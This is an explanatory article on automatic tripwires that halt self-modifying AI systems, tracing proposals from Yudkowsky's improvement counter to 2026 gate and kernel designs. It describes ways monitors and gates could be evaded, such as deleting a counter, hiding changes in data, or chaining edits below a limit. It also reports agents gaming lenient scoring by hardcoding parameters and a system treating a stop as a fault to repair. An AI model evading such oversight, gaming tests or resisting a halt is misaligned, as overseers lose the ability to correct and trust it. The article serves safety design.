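# Tripwires that freeze a self-modifying AI system when it changes too much too fast

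## The proposal and the kind of system it is meant for

In AI safety, a tripwire is an automatic check that stops a system when a monitored quantity passes a set limit. One proposed tripwire is meant for AI systems that can rewrite themselves. It would monitor the changes a system makes to itself and halt all of the system's processes if too much changes too fast. The proposal also includes strict control over copies of the system, because stopping one copy achieves little if another is running elsewhere.

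*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* contains the shortest statement of the idea. A user called Punoxysm posted the essay on 7 March 2014 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of debate about the risks of advanced AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In one sentence, Punoxysm proposes monitoring the source code, setting a threshold for "too much changing too fast" at which a failsafe freezes all computation, and keeping extremely strict control over copies of the source. The sentence doesn't specify a unit of change, a numerical threshold, or how to restart the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had described a counter of improvements with a stopping limit in 2001, and some AI companies now set thresholds for the speed of their own AI development, but Punoxysm's proposal combines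 a speed threshold with an automatic stop.

### What a self-modifying system changes

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into instructions it can run. In 2014, someone could reasonably picture an AGI as a very large body of source code, with the intelligence in the code. The most capable systems of 2026 are built around a neural network, and most of what the network can do is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The code that runs the network is short by comparison, and it can stay the same whether the weights are good or useless. Ordinary software called the harness surrounds the trained network, or model. It supplies the prompts (the written instructions the model starts from), connects tools such as a web browser, stores memory between tasks and controls what happens next.

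Self-modification has to cover any change that a system makes to the code, weights, prompts, tools or memory that determine its later behaviour. An agent, which is a model whose harness lets it act over many steps, can add one line to its memory file about skipping a slow test and behave differently from then on, without any change to its program code. A training run can also alter every weight in a model without changing the code. A monitor on the source files would detect neither change.

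Two kinds of self-modification are happening in 2026. Some agents edit their own harness by rewriting their prompts, writing new tools for themselves or revising their control code, and then run with the changes. At AI companies, models write much of the code used to build their successors. This second kind is self-modification only in a loose sense, because people still choose what to train, and the changes occur across a company's line of models rather than within a single running program. The worry about speed applies to both kinds.

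### Why speed is the thing to watch

The worry is a feedback loop in which a system good enough at designing AI to improve itself becomes better at designing AI, so its next improvement may come sooner or be larger. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, Salamon and Muehlhauser use the term "intelligence explosion" for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to much more capable systems. A hard takeoff is the extreme version, a rise from modest to far superhuman ability within hours or days.

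A self-modifying system could improve too quickly for people to oversee, as a toy example shows. Suppose the first improvement takes ten days and each one halves the time to the next. The fifth arrives after about 19.4 days and the tenth after about 19.98, so improvements six to ten all fall within about fifteen hours. There is no reason to think a real system would keep to that schedule, but a team that reviewed such a system once a week would find nothing new on day 7 and one improvement on day 14. Its next chance to intervene would be on day 21, after all ten had happened. The case for an automatic halt is that it acts at machine speed.

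The likelihood of such a takeoff is disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), the Center on Long-Term Risk expected a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances, though it did not rule out a single project racing ahead. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts estimated a base rate from the history of technology. Single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. The group had verified around five, though its investigation was unfinished. It found the arguments for treating AGI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

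A commenter under Punoxysm's post reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The commenter argued that the people and software that build AI are together already far more capable than any individual, so the feedback loop is already running, and a takeoff would start earlier and go slower than in the dramatic picture. The commenter compared this to pushing lumps of plutonium together, where the spontaneous fission already under way brings the reaction to a massive power level before the multiplication factor passes 1.

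If the sceptics are right, a tripwire would have few hard takeoffs to stop, and its false alarms (halts when nothing was wrong) would count more heavily against it. It would still serve the more modest purpose of keeping changes from coming faster than people can read them.

### The premise that early systems will be weak

Punoxysm intended the proposal for the period between the first AGI and any system able to improve itself explosively. That period could last several years, with people building AGIs of varying design and intelligence. Ordinary computer security would be enough to contain them, and researchers could learn by experiment what nobody can work out in advance. The alternative in 2014 was a mathematical guarantee of safety, and the essay opens with an imagined government project in 2040 whose schedule doesn't allow time for one.

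Explosive self-improvement, on this account, requires the ability to modify one's own code, access to resources such as time, data and hardware, and enough intelligence to choose modifications that help. Developers can restrict the first two directly. They can run the system in a sandbox, where it cannot affect outside software, limit its hardware, and perhaps require human approval for any data it receives. Punoxysm expected early systems to lack the third, because prototypes are slow and fragile compared with later versions of the same technology. The first AGI would therefore be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity", closer to the experimental reactor of 1942 than to the bomb test of 1945. A large project would also make escape difficult, because it could develop safeguards alongside the AI.

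The experiments would include honeypots (staged temptations that might draw out malevolent behaviour) and tests of how far self-modification damages the constraints developers imposed. A tripwire would need the second kind of test anyway.

Several commenters objected to the timing. One argued that self-improvement might be the only feasible way to build a human-level AGI, short of copying a human brain into a computer. Such a system would start below human level, redesign itself, and pass human level without stopping there for anyone to study it. The commenter cited evolution, which produced people despite having virtually no intelligence. The reply was that software design is hard, that a designer less intelligent than its makers is unlikely to succeed where they failed, and that hardware still limits what a system can do. A logic solver five times faster than the industry's best would not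 make its owner omniscient. Neither side had a working system as evidence. If the objector was right, the tripwire would matter more but deserve less trust, because it would have to work the first time, on a system whose makers had never watched it change quickly.

Another commenter doubted the big project. They expected programs that can manage a company, do research or write other programs to come first, with general AI as a small final step that takes ideas more than resources. By 2026 programs that write programs are ordinary commercial products, which fits that forecast better than it fits the idea of a single sealed laboratory. Another objection was that armies have enemies and companies have rivals, so a researcher with a slow, cautious plan may not get to carry it out. A reply cited the Space Race as a high-pressure effort that still put a fairly high emphasis on safety. Elsewhere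 in the thread, someone else noted that the Challenger shuttle and the Chernobyl power plant, both of which ended in disaster, were also large, well-funded efforts.

Punoxysm suggested that readers who reject the premise could still treat the precautions as redundancy, in case an organisation goes ahead before anyone can guarantee safety. This weaker claim is enough to make the tripwire worth designing, but it gives no assurance that the system will not be smart enough to get around it.

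### Tripwires in Bostrom's sense

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in the same year, in chapter 9 of his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom's tripwires test a system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. They can test its behaviour, ability or content, and developers might combine them with honeypots. Bostrom classes them as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do without changing its goals. LessWrong's *Tripwire* entry, last edited in 2024, defines a tripwire more narrowly, as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (goals at odds with those of the makers) and automatically shuts the system down.

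A check on how fast the source changes is most naturally a test of content, since it looks at what the system is made of. However, the reason for running it concerns the system's ability. It does not directly detect misalignment, because a system can change quickly without harm or become misaligned through a few slow edits that stay well below the limit.

Grace also cautioned that capability control methods such as boxing (cutting off contact with the outside world), deliberate stunting and tripwires seem to stall a dangerous system without making it safe to use. Meanwhile, somebody less careful may build an unconstrained system that overtakes it. She thought this view might be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

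In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) uses "tripwire capabilities" for AI abilities that require a company to have specific precautions in place, such as the ability to advise a novice on making a chemical weapon. If the company lacks those precautions, it must delay development or deployment. People test for these abilities and then act on a policy, whereas the tripwire on a self-modifying system freezes the system automatically when a number passes its limit.

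### Five parts, and the objections to each

Anyone who sets out to build the safeguard has five things to settle:

1. What the monitor watches: the source alone, or also the weights, prompts, tools and memory.
2. The measure, which turns a change into a number.
3. The limit, the value at which the tripwire acts. For a rate of change this also requires something to divide by, such as hours, computing steps or human reviews.
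4. The halt: which processes stop, what state survives for inspection, and who may restart the system.
5. The custody of copies: who holds the source and the weights, and where anyone may run them.

On what a tripwire should watch, a commenter under Punoxysm's post argued that constraining a program's environment cannot prevent self-modification if the environment allows general computation. The program can always include an interpreter, software that carries out instructions stored as data, so its behaviour can change while its original source stays the same. The commenter called the resulting slowdown "mild". A reply called it "gargantuan", said that developers could make the manoeuvre impossible, and suggested leaving only certain numerical parameters open to change. A reader of Grace's guide raised the same problem, describing an AI that has no access to its code but builds a stronger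 intelligence in its data. Modern systems do not need this manoeuvre, because their weights, prompts and memory are all data that steer behaviour, and using them does not slow the system down.

Another commenter raised a second weakness of watching the source code by mentioning *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture. Thompson described a compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, that inserts a back door into the programs it translates and into new copies of itself, even though the source code looks clean throughout. A monitor would have to check the running program and the tools that built it, as well as the source code.

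Nobody in the thread proposed a measure. The commenter who feared a swift rise past human level considered a shut-down that acts at a certain level of intelligence, but set it aside because it is "completely unclear how to implement one". Counting changes avoids this problem, since any computer can compare two versions of a file. But the count is only loosely related to danger, because changing one number in the right place can matter more than renaming variables across a thousand lines.

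A commenter discussing periodic inspection wrote that freezing the system's self-modification often would keep it from reaching human-like intelligence in any reasonable time, while freezing it rarely would let it become superhuman between two inspections. A tripwire on the rate of change eases this trade-off somewhat, because it interrupts the system only when changes come fast. But a low limit would still cause constant interruptions, and a high one could let a dangerous change through without a halt.

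On the halt, one participant pointed out that self-modification is an inherent part of some designs. Developers can close an input or output channel and keep the rest running, but they cannot keep such a system running with self-modification switched off, so they have to start the next experiment from scratch. The opposing view was that developers could freeze only the ability to self-modify and examine the machine as it stands. Whether a system can keep working after such a freeze depends on its design. An agent that edits its harness can continue with those files locked, but a system that must learn continuously to do its job cannot continue once its learning is frozen.

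The thread's participants came closest to agreeing on how to handle copies of the AI. One commenter observed that taking source code from a contained AI and using it elsewhere is partly letting the AI out, especially if nobody understands well how it works. The person who replied agreed, saying that a backup on tape is reasonable but that nobody should run it outside the most secure facilities.

If the people watching a sandbox keep running the programs that look promising and halt the others, a program can get past them without understanding them. Trying random things and repeating whatever the watchers let through can be enough. Similarly, a developer who deletes the offending change after each halt and restarts the system is in effect searching for changes that the tripwire does not catch.

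## The first full design: counting improvements and stopping at a limit

Nearly thirteen years before Punoxysm's post, Yudkowsky (2001) worked out much of what that one-sentence proposal left open. His book *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is about how to build an AI whose goals benefit people, which he calls Friendly AI. A few pages near the end, under the heading "Controlled Ascent", present a design with a unit of change, a numerical limit, graded responses, and an argument for why the system itself should go along with being stopped.

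### Why the system would have to wait

A hard takeoff becomes possible once a system has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither condition depends on how much progress the programmers have made on its goals. Because hardware keeps improving, the later someone builds a working AI, the less intelligent it needs to be for a takeoff to start, and the faster the takeoff will go.

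A controlled ascent is a temporary delay to let the programmers catch up. Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the book *Creating Friendly AI* describes it as asking the AI to hold off on a hard takeoff. The AI must be able to understand such a request, so for more primitive systems Yudkowsky proposes a counter in ordinary program code.

Yudkowsky's example of a system that should have had an improvement counter is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. He thinks the risk of a hard takeoff was tiny when Lenat first ran it, but real, because nobody had run such a program before. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously a reported three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and eventually published calculations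 ruling it out. Adding a counter takes so little effort that he wants one in every recursively self-improving system, even those nobody expects to become generally intelligent.

### A limit of 50,000 in a day

The design uses an imaginary program called RSIS, for "recursively self-improving system", built roughly like Eurisko. Each time RSIS creates a heuristic, improves an old one, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery, a counter records one improvement. Suppose RSIS averages 1,000 improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, a second piece of code pages the programmers, saves the system's state and shuts it down.

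The program compares the count with the limit every time it registers an improvement. The comparison takes almost no computation, and Yudkowsky thought an hourly check would be too infrequent, because a program making full use of a 2 GHz processor might improve itself a great deal in an hour.

A worked case shows how much the hourly check could miss. Suppose the pace of improvement doubles every five minutes. An hour contains twelve doublings, so the pace grows 4,096-fold between one check and the next. If the system starts at its normal pace, the number of improvements after t minutes is

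N(t) = r × (5 / ln 2) × (2^(t/5) − 1)

where r is the starting pace, about 0.69 improvements a minute. After one hour the total is about 20,500, so an hourly check at that moment finds the system well under its limit. It passes 50,000 about six and a half minutes later. By the next hourly check the total would be about 84 million. A check at every improvement stops it at 50,000.

The figures of 1,000 and 50,000 are Yudkowsky's illustrations and don't come from any running program. He expects almost every alert to be a false alarm about a takeoff, since a steep rise in improvements may stop almost at once. He still thinks the halt is worth having, because a program left running overnight shouldn't be unrecognisable in the morning, and if it is going to improve rapidly, it's better for that to happen while the team is present.

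### Counting what nobody has validated

A fixed window of 24 hours misses slower, sustained change. A system making 49,000 improvements a day would never trip the limit, though it would make nearly 36 million in two years. This matters if, as Yudkowsky later held in *What I Think, If Not Why*, the core of his argument about takeoffs does not require one lasting a week and would still hold for one lasting two years. The fixed window would also halt a fast system even when the whole team is watching it and sees no reason to stop.

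The book's more general version counts improvements that no human has validated, instead of using a clock. A programmer presses a switch or types a command to approve every improvement made up to half an hour ago, which lowers the count. If the team does this at the end of each working day, a system running at its normal pace should never come near the limit.

Yudkowsky also replaced the immediate shutdown, which he considered too extreme, "verging on the adversarial", with a response in stages. The table lists the stages and when a system would reach each one, starting from a count of zero with nobody validating.

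| Unvalidated improvements | Response | At 10,000 an hour | At a normal pace that doubles every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Early alert to the programmers | 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| 50,000 | Self-improvement switched off | 5 hours | 66 minutes |
| 51,000 | State saved, system shut down | 6 minutes later | 9 seconds later |
| 51,050 | Emergency shutdown, for systems of intermediate ability | 18 seconds later | under half a second later |

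The times in the last two rows assume that the earlier responses fail and the system continues at the same pace. The margin of 1,000 between the switch-off and the shutdown allows for learning that may run automatically and add a few improvements after the system has stopped pursuing them. Programmers can also use the switched-off state in everyday work, to make a set of coordinated changes without the system changing itself at the same time.

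Yudkowsky imagines the whole team going on holiday for two weeks. At its normal pace, the system would make 14,000 improvements in that time, triggering the early alert on the tenth day but staying far below the limit for a halt. It would have to average about 3,600 improvements a day, more than three times its usual pace, to reach that limit before the team returned.

At 10,000 improvements an hour, an unwatched system reaches the limit in five hours. If the programmers validate once an hour, each time approving everything up to half an hour earlier, the count moves between 5,000 and 15,000 and the system keeps running at full speed. The 24-hour version would have stopped it after five hours whether anyone was watching or not. When the pace doubles every five minutes, less than twelve minutes pass between the early alert and the limit, so at night the automatic stop would have to halt the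 system without the programmers' help.

This version is better than the fixed window because the system's freedom to change depends on human attention, but that attention may be superficial. Ten thousand improvements an hour is nearly three a second, too fast for anyone to read. Even the normal 1,000, spread over an eight-hour day, is one every 29 seconds. Yudkowsky says that pressing the button means roughly that the programmers have been watching and the system still looked all right half an hour ago. Pressing it is therefore a judgement about how the system seems to be behaving, and a team that pressed it out of habit would keep the count low whatever the system was doing.

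### What the counter would miss

Yudkowsky claims that the simple counter gives 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, but he acknowledges that it can't detect a takeoff that shows up only in the quality of the improvements. A small parameter adjustment and a new method of learning each add one to the count. Ten changes that each double the system's speed would make it 1,024 times faster but add only ten to the count.

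A program might also reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. At the normal pace those would take fifty days, and a team that validated every evening would see only normal daily totals on the counter.

The program might even delete the counter. Nothing in its picture of itself explains what the counter is for, so it could mistake the counter for a bug and remove it "all unawares", with no hostile intent. Yudkowsky replies that fifty normal days' worth of improvements probably won't enable the program to rewrite all its source code, so the limit would stop it early enough for the programmers to add an explanation the next morning before restarting it. But he has already conceded that 50,000 improvements might be enough for general intelligence, in which case they would also be enough for the program to rewrite all its source code.

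Another gap, which he doesn't discuss, is that the counter registers only changes that succeed. If the program alters a parameter and makes itself worse, or damages a constraint its makers added, the count stays the same. Punoxysm's phrase "too much changing too fast" would cover such damage. The counter also depends on the program to register its own improvements, so a change made in a way the programmers didn't anticipate isn't counted.

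### Making the stop a goal the system shares

Yudkowsky estimates that the counter, its shutdown and some groundwork in the system's goals make up only a quarter of a controlled ascent system. After a shutdown, the programmers have a lot of work to do before they can safely restart the system, and they have to do it without the system's help. He would much prefer that the system keep running, stop improving itself and talk to them.

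Stopping the system requires its cooperation once it is clever enough to notice the stop. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the system thinks, "Hey, something shut me down for eight hours!" and wonders whether that is a bad thing. A program that values self-improvement has good reason to treat the stop as a fault and repair it. Omohundro (2008) argues that a system has endless ways around internal restrictions unless their makers formulate them extremely carefully, and that trying to stop or limit self-improvement will probably not be viable in the end. Yudkowsky agrees that imposed code eventually fails, so he tries to remove the system's motive for getting around it. He writes that beyond a certain level of ability, safeguards have to be cooperative, meaning justified within the system's own goals.

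In the goal system he proposes, only Friendliness is desirable for its own sake. Everything else has value because the system predicts that it leads to Friendliness. Self-improvement is desirable because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so the programmers can change the value of self-improvement by changing that prediction, without a separate rule to overrule the goal. They add the prediction that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may lead away from Friendliness. The system then compares its growth with the guidance it has received. The improvements counter can roughly measure growth, and the validation button can roughly measure guidance.

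In Yudkowsky's example, each further increment of long-term growth is ordinarily worth +1000. After 50,000 unwatched improvements, the value drops to −100, and the system stops activities that serve only long-term growth and calls the programmers. If growth continues past 51,000, the value drops to −10,000 and the system puts itself into stasis until the programmers arrive. The −100 penalty is presumably mild so that the system doesn't shut everything down to prevent a little automatic learning, while −10,000 is large enough to justify a shutdown. Both penalties apply only to further growth. If they also applied to past improvements, a system over the limit would have a reason to undo its development back to infancy.

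A system that understood the reason for the stop could also apply it where the counter fails. It might notice and report improvements that the counter had missed and that didn't match the guidance it had received. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about a related rule, which says the AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. He argues that a system that fully understood why this rule exists would recreate it if somebody deleted it. He admits that giving a system that much understanding would take considerable effort.

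This part of the design has no direct counterpart in the AI systems of 2026, because a trained neural network has no known entry for the value of further growth that a developer could set to −100. Developers can train a model to accept a stop, or instruct it to in a prompt, but they then have to test whether it does. The improvements counter is easier to reproduce, since a developer can easily add one to an agent's harness.

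### Why a system would agree, and for how long

The argument for an AI agreeing to be stopped relies on what Yudkowsky calls an ethical injunction, a rule with no exceptions for cases where a system is more likely to break the rule wrongly than rightly. A young AI that decides it should go on improving unsupervised might be right, but it is more likely that something has gone wrong with it, and the AI might be unable to tell which is true. A sound system can therefore want a stop that will bind its future self, even though the stop may occasionally block something good. A Friendly system has reason to favour a safeguard that hampers it slightly but would hamper an unFriendly system greatly. A short wait also does little harm to a system that is always improving.

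This assumes that the system's goals are still sound when it considers the argument. Yudkowsky accepts that a system whose goals have already failed probably won't care about injunctions. They are mainly useful earlier, while the system is still sound and can help its programmers prepare for a later failure, for instance by keeping a record of its thoughts that it can't alter.

For systems of intermediate ability, which can represent the goal of stopping but don't yet know all the code they run on, Yudkowsky combines the two approaches. They get a goal of halting improvement at 50,000 improvements, a goal of shutting down at 51,000, and code that forces a shutdown at 51,050 in case the goals don't work. The code is more effective if the system doesn't know about it, but a system that later discovers it may reasonably wonder what else its makers have hidden. Yudkowsky therefore allows the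 hidden code only if the programmers could later justify it to the system. The system would have to agree that its earlier self was fallible enough to need a backup, or at least be able to see the code as an honest mistake.

Bill Hibbard, a critic who wanted government regulation of AI, complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that neither the book nor the guidelines based on it set a rigorous standard for key terms such as "mistaken". Programmers, or the AI itself, would have to decide what the terms meant, and he expected wealthy organisations to choose meanings that suited them. This objection applies less to the number 50,000 than to most of the book, because a program can compare two numbers without interpreting anything. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement and what counts as guidance, and a company in a hurry could define both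 so that the stop almost never applied.

Yudkowsky thinks even a willing system could wait only for a while, because no sound goal system could justify a permanent delay, or a string of temporary ones that amounted to loss of nerve. At what he calls the Bayesian Boundary, the AI understands its programmers so well that nothing they say tells it anything new, so pressing the validation button would give it no information. Before that point, a system might predict that the programmers would approve and count the prediction as approval. He suggests guarding against this by telling the system that human guidance is too uncertain a process for it to simulate.

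Yudkowsky also sees a risk that the shared goal would be redundant. A system that can work out for itself why it should slow down probably has goals good enough to survive a takeoff at any speed, so it would gain little from a stop. The stop is useful only if a less developed system can accept the reason for it. For that, he writes, it "appears" to be sufficient that the system treats its current goals as possibly wrong, takes what the programmers tell it as evidence about the right ones, and believes that it makes mistakes. He bases this on reasoning about goal systems, not on an experiment.

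## Deciding what may change and checking each change before it runs

Yudkowsky's counter relies on the program to report its own changes, but in 2026 most of the places where an agent can change itself are outside the program code. Before choosing a limit, the builder has to list those places, decide which ones the system may change, and set the tests that each proposed change must pass.

### What the monitor has to cover

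Changes to the harness can matter as much as changes to the weights. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. It also cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how often its models attack computers outside their assignment. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with a released product's harness and prompt instead of a research test's. That figure comes from the developer and covers a single evaluation, but a harness edit with the opposite effect would be well worth catching.

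Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. They call a change material if it alters any of these components, the model paired with the harness, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. They wrote the list for documentation, but it also works as a monitor's checklist once the builder adds the model's weights and anything the system creates outside itself.

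| What can change | A change worth catching | What to compare or watch |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | A new branch that bypasses a check | A fingerprint of every file |
| Settings | A different model in one role | The values in force in the running system |
| Prompts | A deleted instruction to ask first | The full text, version by version |
| Memory | A saved note that a certain warning is harmless | Every entry that outlasts the task |
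| Tools | New behaviour in a tool that someone has already vetted | The tool's code and description |
| Permissions | Write access to another folder | The rules in force, and who authorised each |
| Weights | A further training run | A fingerprint of the weight files |
| Programs the system writes and runs | A script that starts a second agent | Running processes and the files they leave |
| Successors built elsewhere | A training job on rented computers | Network traffic, spending and login credentials |

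A builder who rents a model through a provider's interface has no weight files to fingerprint and has to rely on the provider's version name. Successors are even harder to guard against, because the system can build one without changing any of its own files. The builder can only restrict the system's network access, money and credentials.

### When thinking itself changes the program

One objection is that a list like this assumes a boundary between code and data that many designs don't have. One of Punoxysm's commenters described a kind of system that cannot run with self-modification switched off, where every stored conclusion changes later behaviour. Language-model agents have a milder version of the problem, because everything a model writes while working becomes part of the text that steers its next step. A monitor that counted each of those steps as self-modification would raise alarms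 constantly, but one that ignored all stored text would miss changes to the memory file.

The builder can instead draw the line between what disappears when a task ends and what lasts. During a task, the agent can freely write notes and scratch programs in a sandbox that the harness deletes afterwards. Anything meant to last has to leave the sandbox by one route, where the monitor records it and it must pass a gate, which is a check on a single proposed change before it takes effect. Locking the files isn't enough, because *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that locks which stop an attacker from altering an agent's own files also block the agent's legitimate updates.

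This arrangement has two weak points. A lot can change unrecorded during a long task, so each run needs a cap on time or spending. And a system that must learn continuously has no natural endpoint, so the builder has to impose one, for example by comparing the system's full state at fixed intervals.

### Fingerprints and signed versions

The easiest way to detect that a file has changed is to compare hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters, which begins 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. A monitor can therefore store the fingerprint of each approved file, recompute it later and compare the two. This works as well for a huge weight file as for a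 one-line setting.

A fingerprint mismatch proves that something changed, but doesn't show what changed or by how much. Judging the size of a change requires a measure of distance between versions. Fingerprints are most useful for parts that should stay the same. An agent's memory changes legitimately all day, so its fingerprint would never match. Gertler and colleagues propose saving a copy or hash of the whole configuration at the start and end of a run, along with a log of the material changes in between. Somebody also has to keep the files themselves, because a file can't be reconstructed from its hash.

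If the system can write to the list of approved fingerprints, it can change a file and then update the list to match. Digital signatures prevent this. The builder signs the fingerprint of each approved version with a private key, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses to load anything without a valid one. The system cannot sign an altered version without the private key, so that key has to stay out of its reach. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, keeps the agent's private key in a small trusted component and assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the trusted core. A key for signing versions needs the same protection.

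A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved exactly those bytes, but the keyholder may have approved something dangerous, or the system may have loaded the approved file and then altered the copy in working memory. Tools on someone else's server create another gap. In a rug-pull attack, a tool changes after someone has vetted it, and the system still trusts it. A fingerprint of the tool's description catches a rewritten description, but the server can also change its behavior while leaving the description the same.

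### A kernel the system cannot write to

If these checks are stored in files that the system may edit, the system can delete them, as Yudkowsky feared his imaginary program might delete its counter by mistake. Builders therefore split the system into a part it can edit and a kernel, which it cannot write to.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher, gives a worked example. It describes an agent that searches for solutions to open problems in mathematics, computing and engineering, and can also propose changes to itself. Its editable part, the "genome", holds the prompts, the tools, the procedure for proposing changes and a playbook of lessons from earlier runs. The kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the version history, the budget and the gate. The genome includes everything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change,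 but nothing that would let it change its own score.

Ganesan enforces the split by restricting what the agents can access. They work in sandboxes that do not contain the kernel's code, the scoring programs or any credentials, so they cannot edit any of these. The kernel also records the agents' tool calls itself and never relies on their reports.

Telling an agent not to change a file is a weaker protection than giving it no access to the file. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts under a "constitution" that it always has loaded. The agent may not delete the five core principles, several models must review each self-edit, and no code, prompt or argument may delay the operator's emergency stop. Gertler and colleagues point out that a model reads standing instructions but nothing in the text forces it to comply, so any mandatory check needs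 a control outside the model's discretion. For each rule, the builder has to know which process enforces it and whether the agent can write to that process. The builder also has to know who controls any setting that can turn off a check. Ouroboros, for example, skips its review of the whole code base in a low-context mode.

There is also a theoretical reason to rely on access rights. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a program in an idealised class that can inspect and rewrite itself can replace even the part that does the rewriting. This takes at most three steps, and every version along the way still works. Checking that the system still works after each edit therefore cannot, by itself, protect the core. The proof doesn't show that a real agent would find those steps.

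### What the Infinity Machine's gate requires

A change to the genome goes through five stages:

1. A "meta agent", running on the model Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of recent runs and looks for weaknesses. It proposes one edit, along with its evidence, the cause it suspects and the improvements it predicts.
2. The kernel checks that the edit touches at most 12 files, that all of them belong to the genome, and that every kernel file is still identical byte for byte.
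3. The kernel runs the edited version on two sets of small programming tasks. The first covers parsing text files, finding short routes and colouring graphs. The second, which it holds out as a separate check, covers merging intervals and packing bins.
4. The kernel rejects the edit if the score on either set drops by more than 0.03, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times that of the current version.
5. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel does not activate the edit and leaves it for a person to review.

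Holding back the best results makes sense because an unusually large gain is often a sign of a faulty test. While working on its research problems, the system's agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build a neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers using as few parameters as possible. An agent got from five parameters to one in two and a half minutes by turning four of them into constants in the program code, which made the network no smaller in any useful sense.

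### What the gate did in practice

The gate has evaluated one edit that the system wrote for itself. A bug had kept the first 16 problem runs out of the system's memory. After Ganesan fixed it, the system drew four lessons from those runs for its playbook. One was to begin a search by listing the approaches already tried in earlier notes, and another was to run a pilot of about 60 seconds before committing a large budget.

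Grading the new playbook took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. On the first set of tasks it scored 0.944 against the current version's 0.927, and on the held-out set both scored 1.000. Ganesan considers the gain of 0.017 to be within the noise, because each version ran only once per task. The new version cost $5.50 to run, 2.02 times the current version's $2.72, because its lessons made the agent run more experiments, so the gate rejected it. In an earlier trial the meta agent had proposed no change, so the original genome produced all of the system's research results.

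This shows only the gate's cost limit working. None of the other limits was triggered, and the review limit of 0.3 could not have been, because scores run from 0 to 1 and a version that already scores 0.927 can gain at most 0.073. For a limit of 0.3 to be useful, builders have to grade edits on tasks that the current version mostly fails.

The operator kept tables of what the agents had already measured and updated them by hand. These notes were the main way to carry lessons from one session to the next. The operator also wrote new search strategies by hand three times, and two of the system's better results came in sessions that followed. None of these changes went through the gate. They weren't self-modification, because a person made them, but if an agent took over writing the notes, it would change the behaviour of later runs without any check.

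A gate can also fail because its scoring is wrong. In one of the system's three fully autonomous runs, an agent wrote a scoring range the wrong way round, so a solution better than the record would have scored lower than the record. The automatic checks tested whether the scoring program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked solutions correctly. The mistake did no harm because no agent found a solution that beat the record. The same mistake in a gate would let through edits that make the system worse.

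### Three gains of 0.29

The gate compares each edit with the version it would replace. In the grading that Ganesan reports, the scores and the cost are both measured this way, and the review limit, a gain of 0.3, probably is too. If so, a system could start at a score of 0.10 and make three accepted edits that each add 0.29, raising its score to 0.39, then 0.68, then 0.97. The total gain would be 0.87, almost three times the review limit, without a person having looked at any of the edits.

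The other limits have the same gap. Three edits that each raise the cost by half multiply it by about 3.4, and ten multiply it by about 58. The limit of 12 files starts again with each edit and does not restrict how much may change inside a file. Because this kind of gate limits only the size of each edit, the builder also needs a cumulative limit that compares the system with an older, fixed version.

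### Testing a new rule on what already worked

The Infinity Machine gives one example of a gate decision. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,306 changes that agents proposed to their own instructions. In the system it studies, the model's weights stay fixed and the agent adapts by writing rules for itself, such as a reminder to verify a file's location before deleting anything. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules.

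After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress between 0 and 1. The harness starts looking for a concrete failure, such as a wrong tool call, if ten scores in a row bring no gain of at least 0.02 while the best score so far is under 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best so far. A slow start doesn't trigger this search as long as the agent keeps improving. The harness saves the session as a test case only if it finds a failure. The agent can read a notice about the problem and write a rule to prevent it.

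The harness decides whether to keep the rule by replaying up to three saved failures with the rule in place, along with up to two "protected" cases, which are sessions where at least some of the measures were good. The rule must raise the measure it targets by at least 0.05 on at least one failure. The harness discards the rule if any measure falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case, even if the rule helped elsewhere. The rule can already influence the agent's live work during this trial, so the trial only determines which rules persist. The Infinity Machine is stricter because it grades an edit before activating it.

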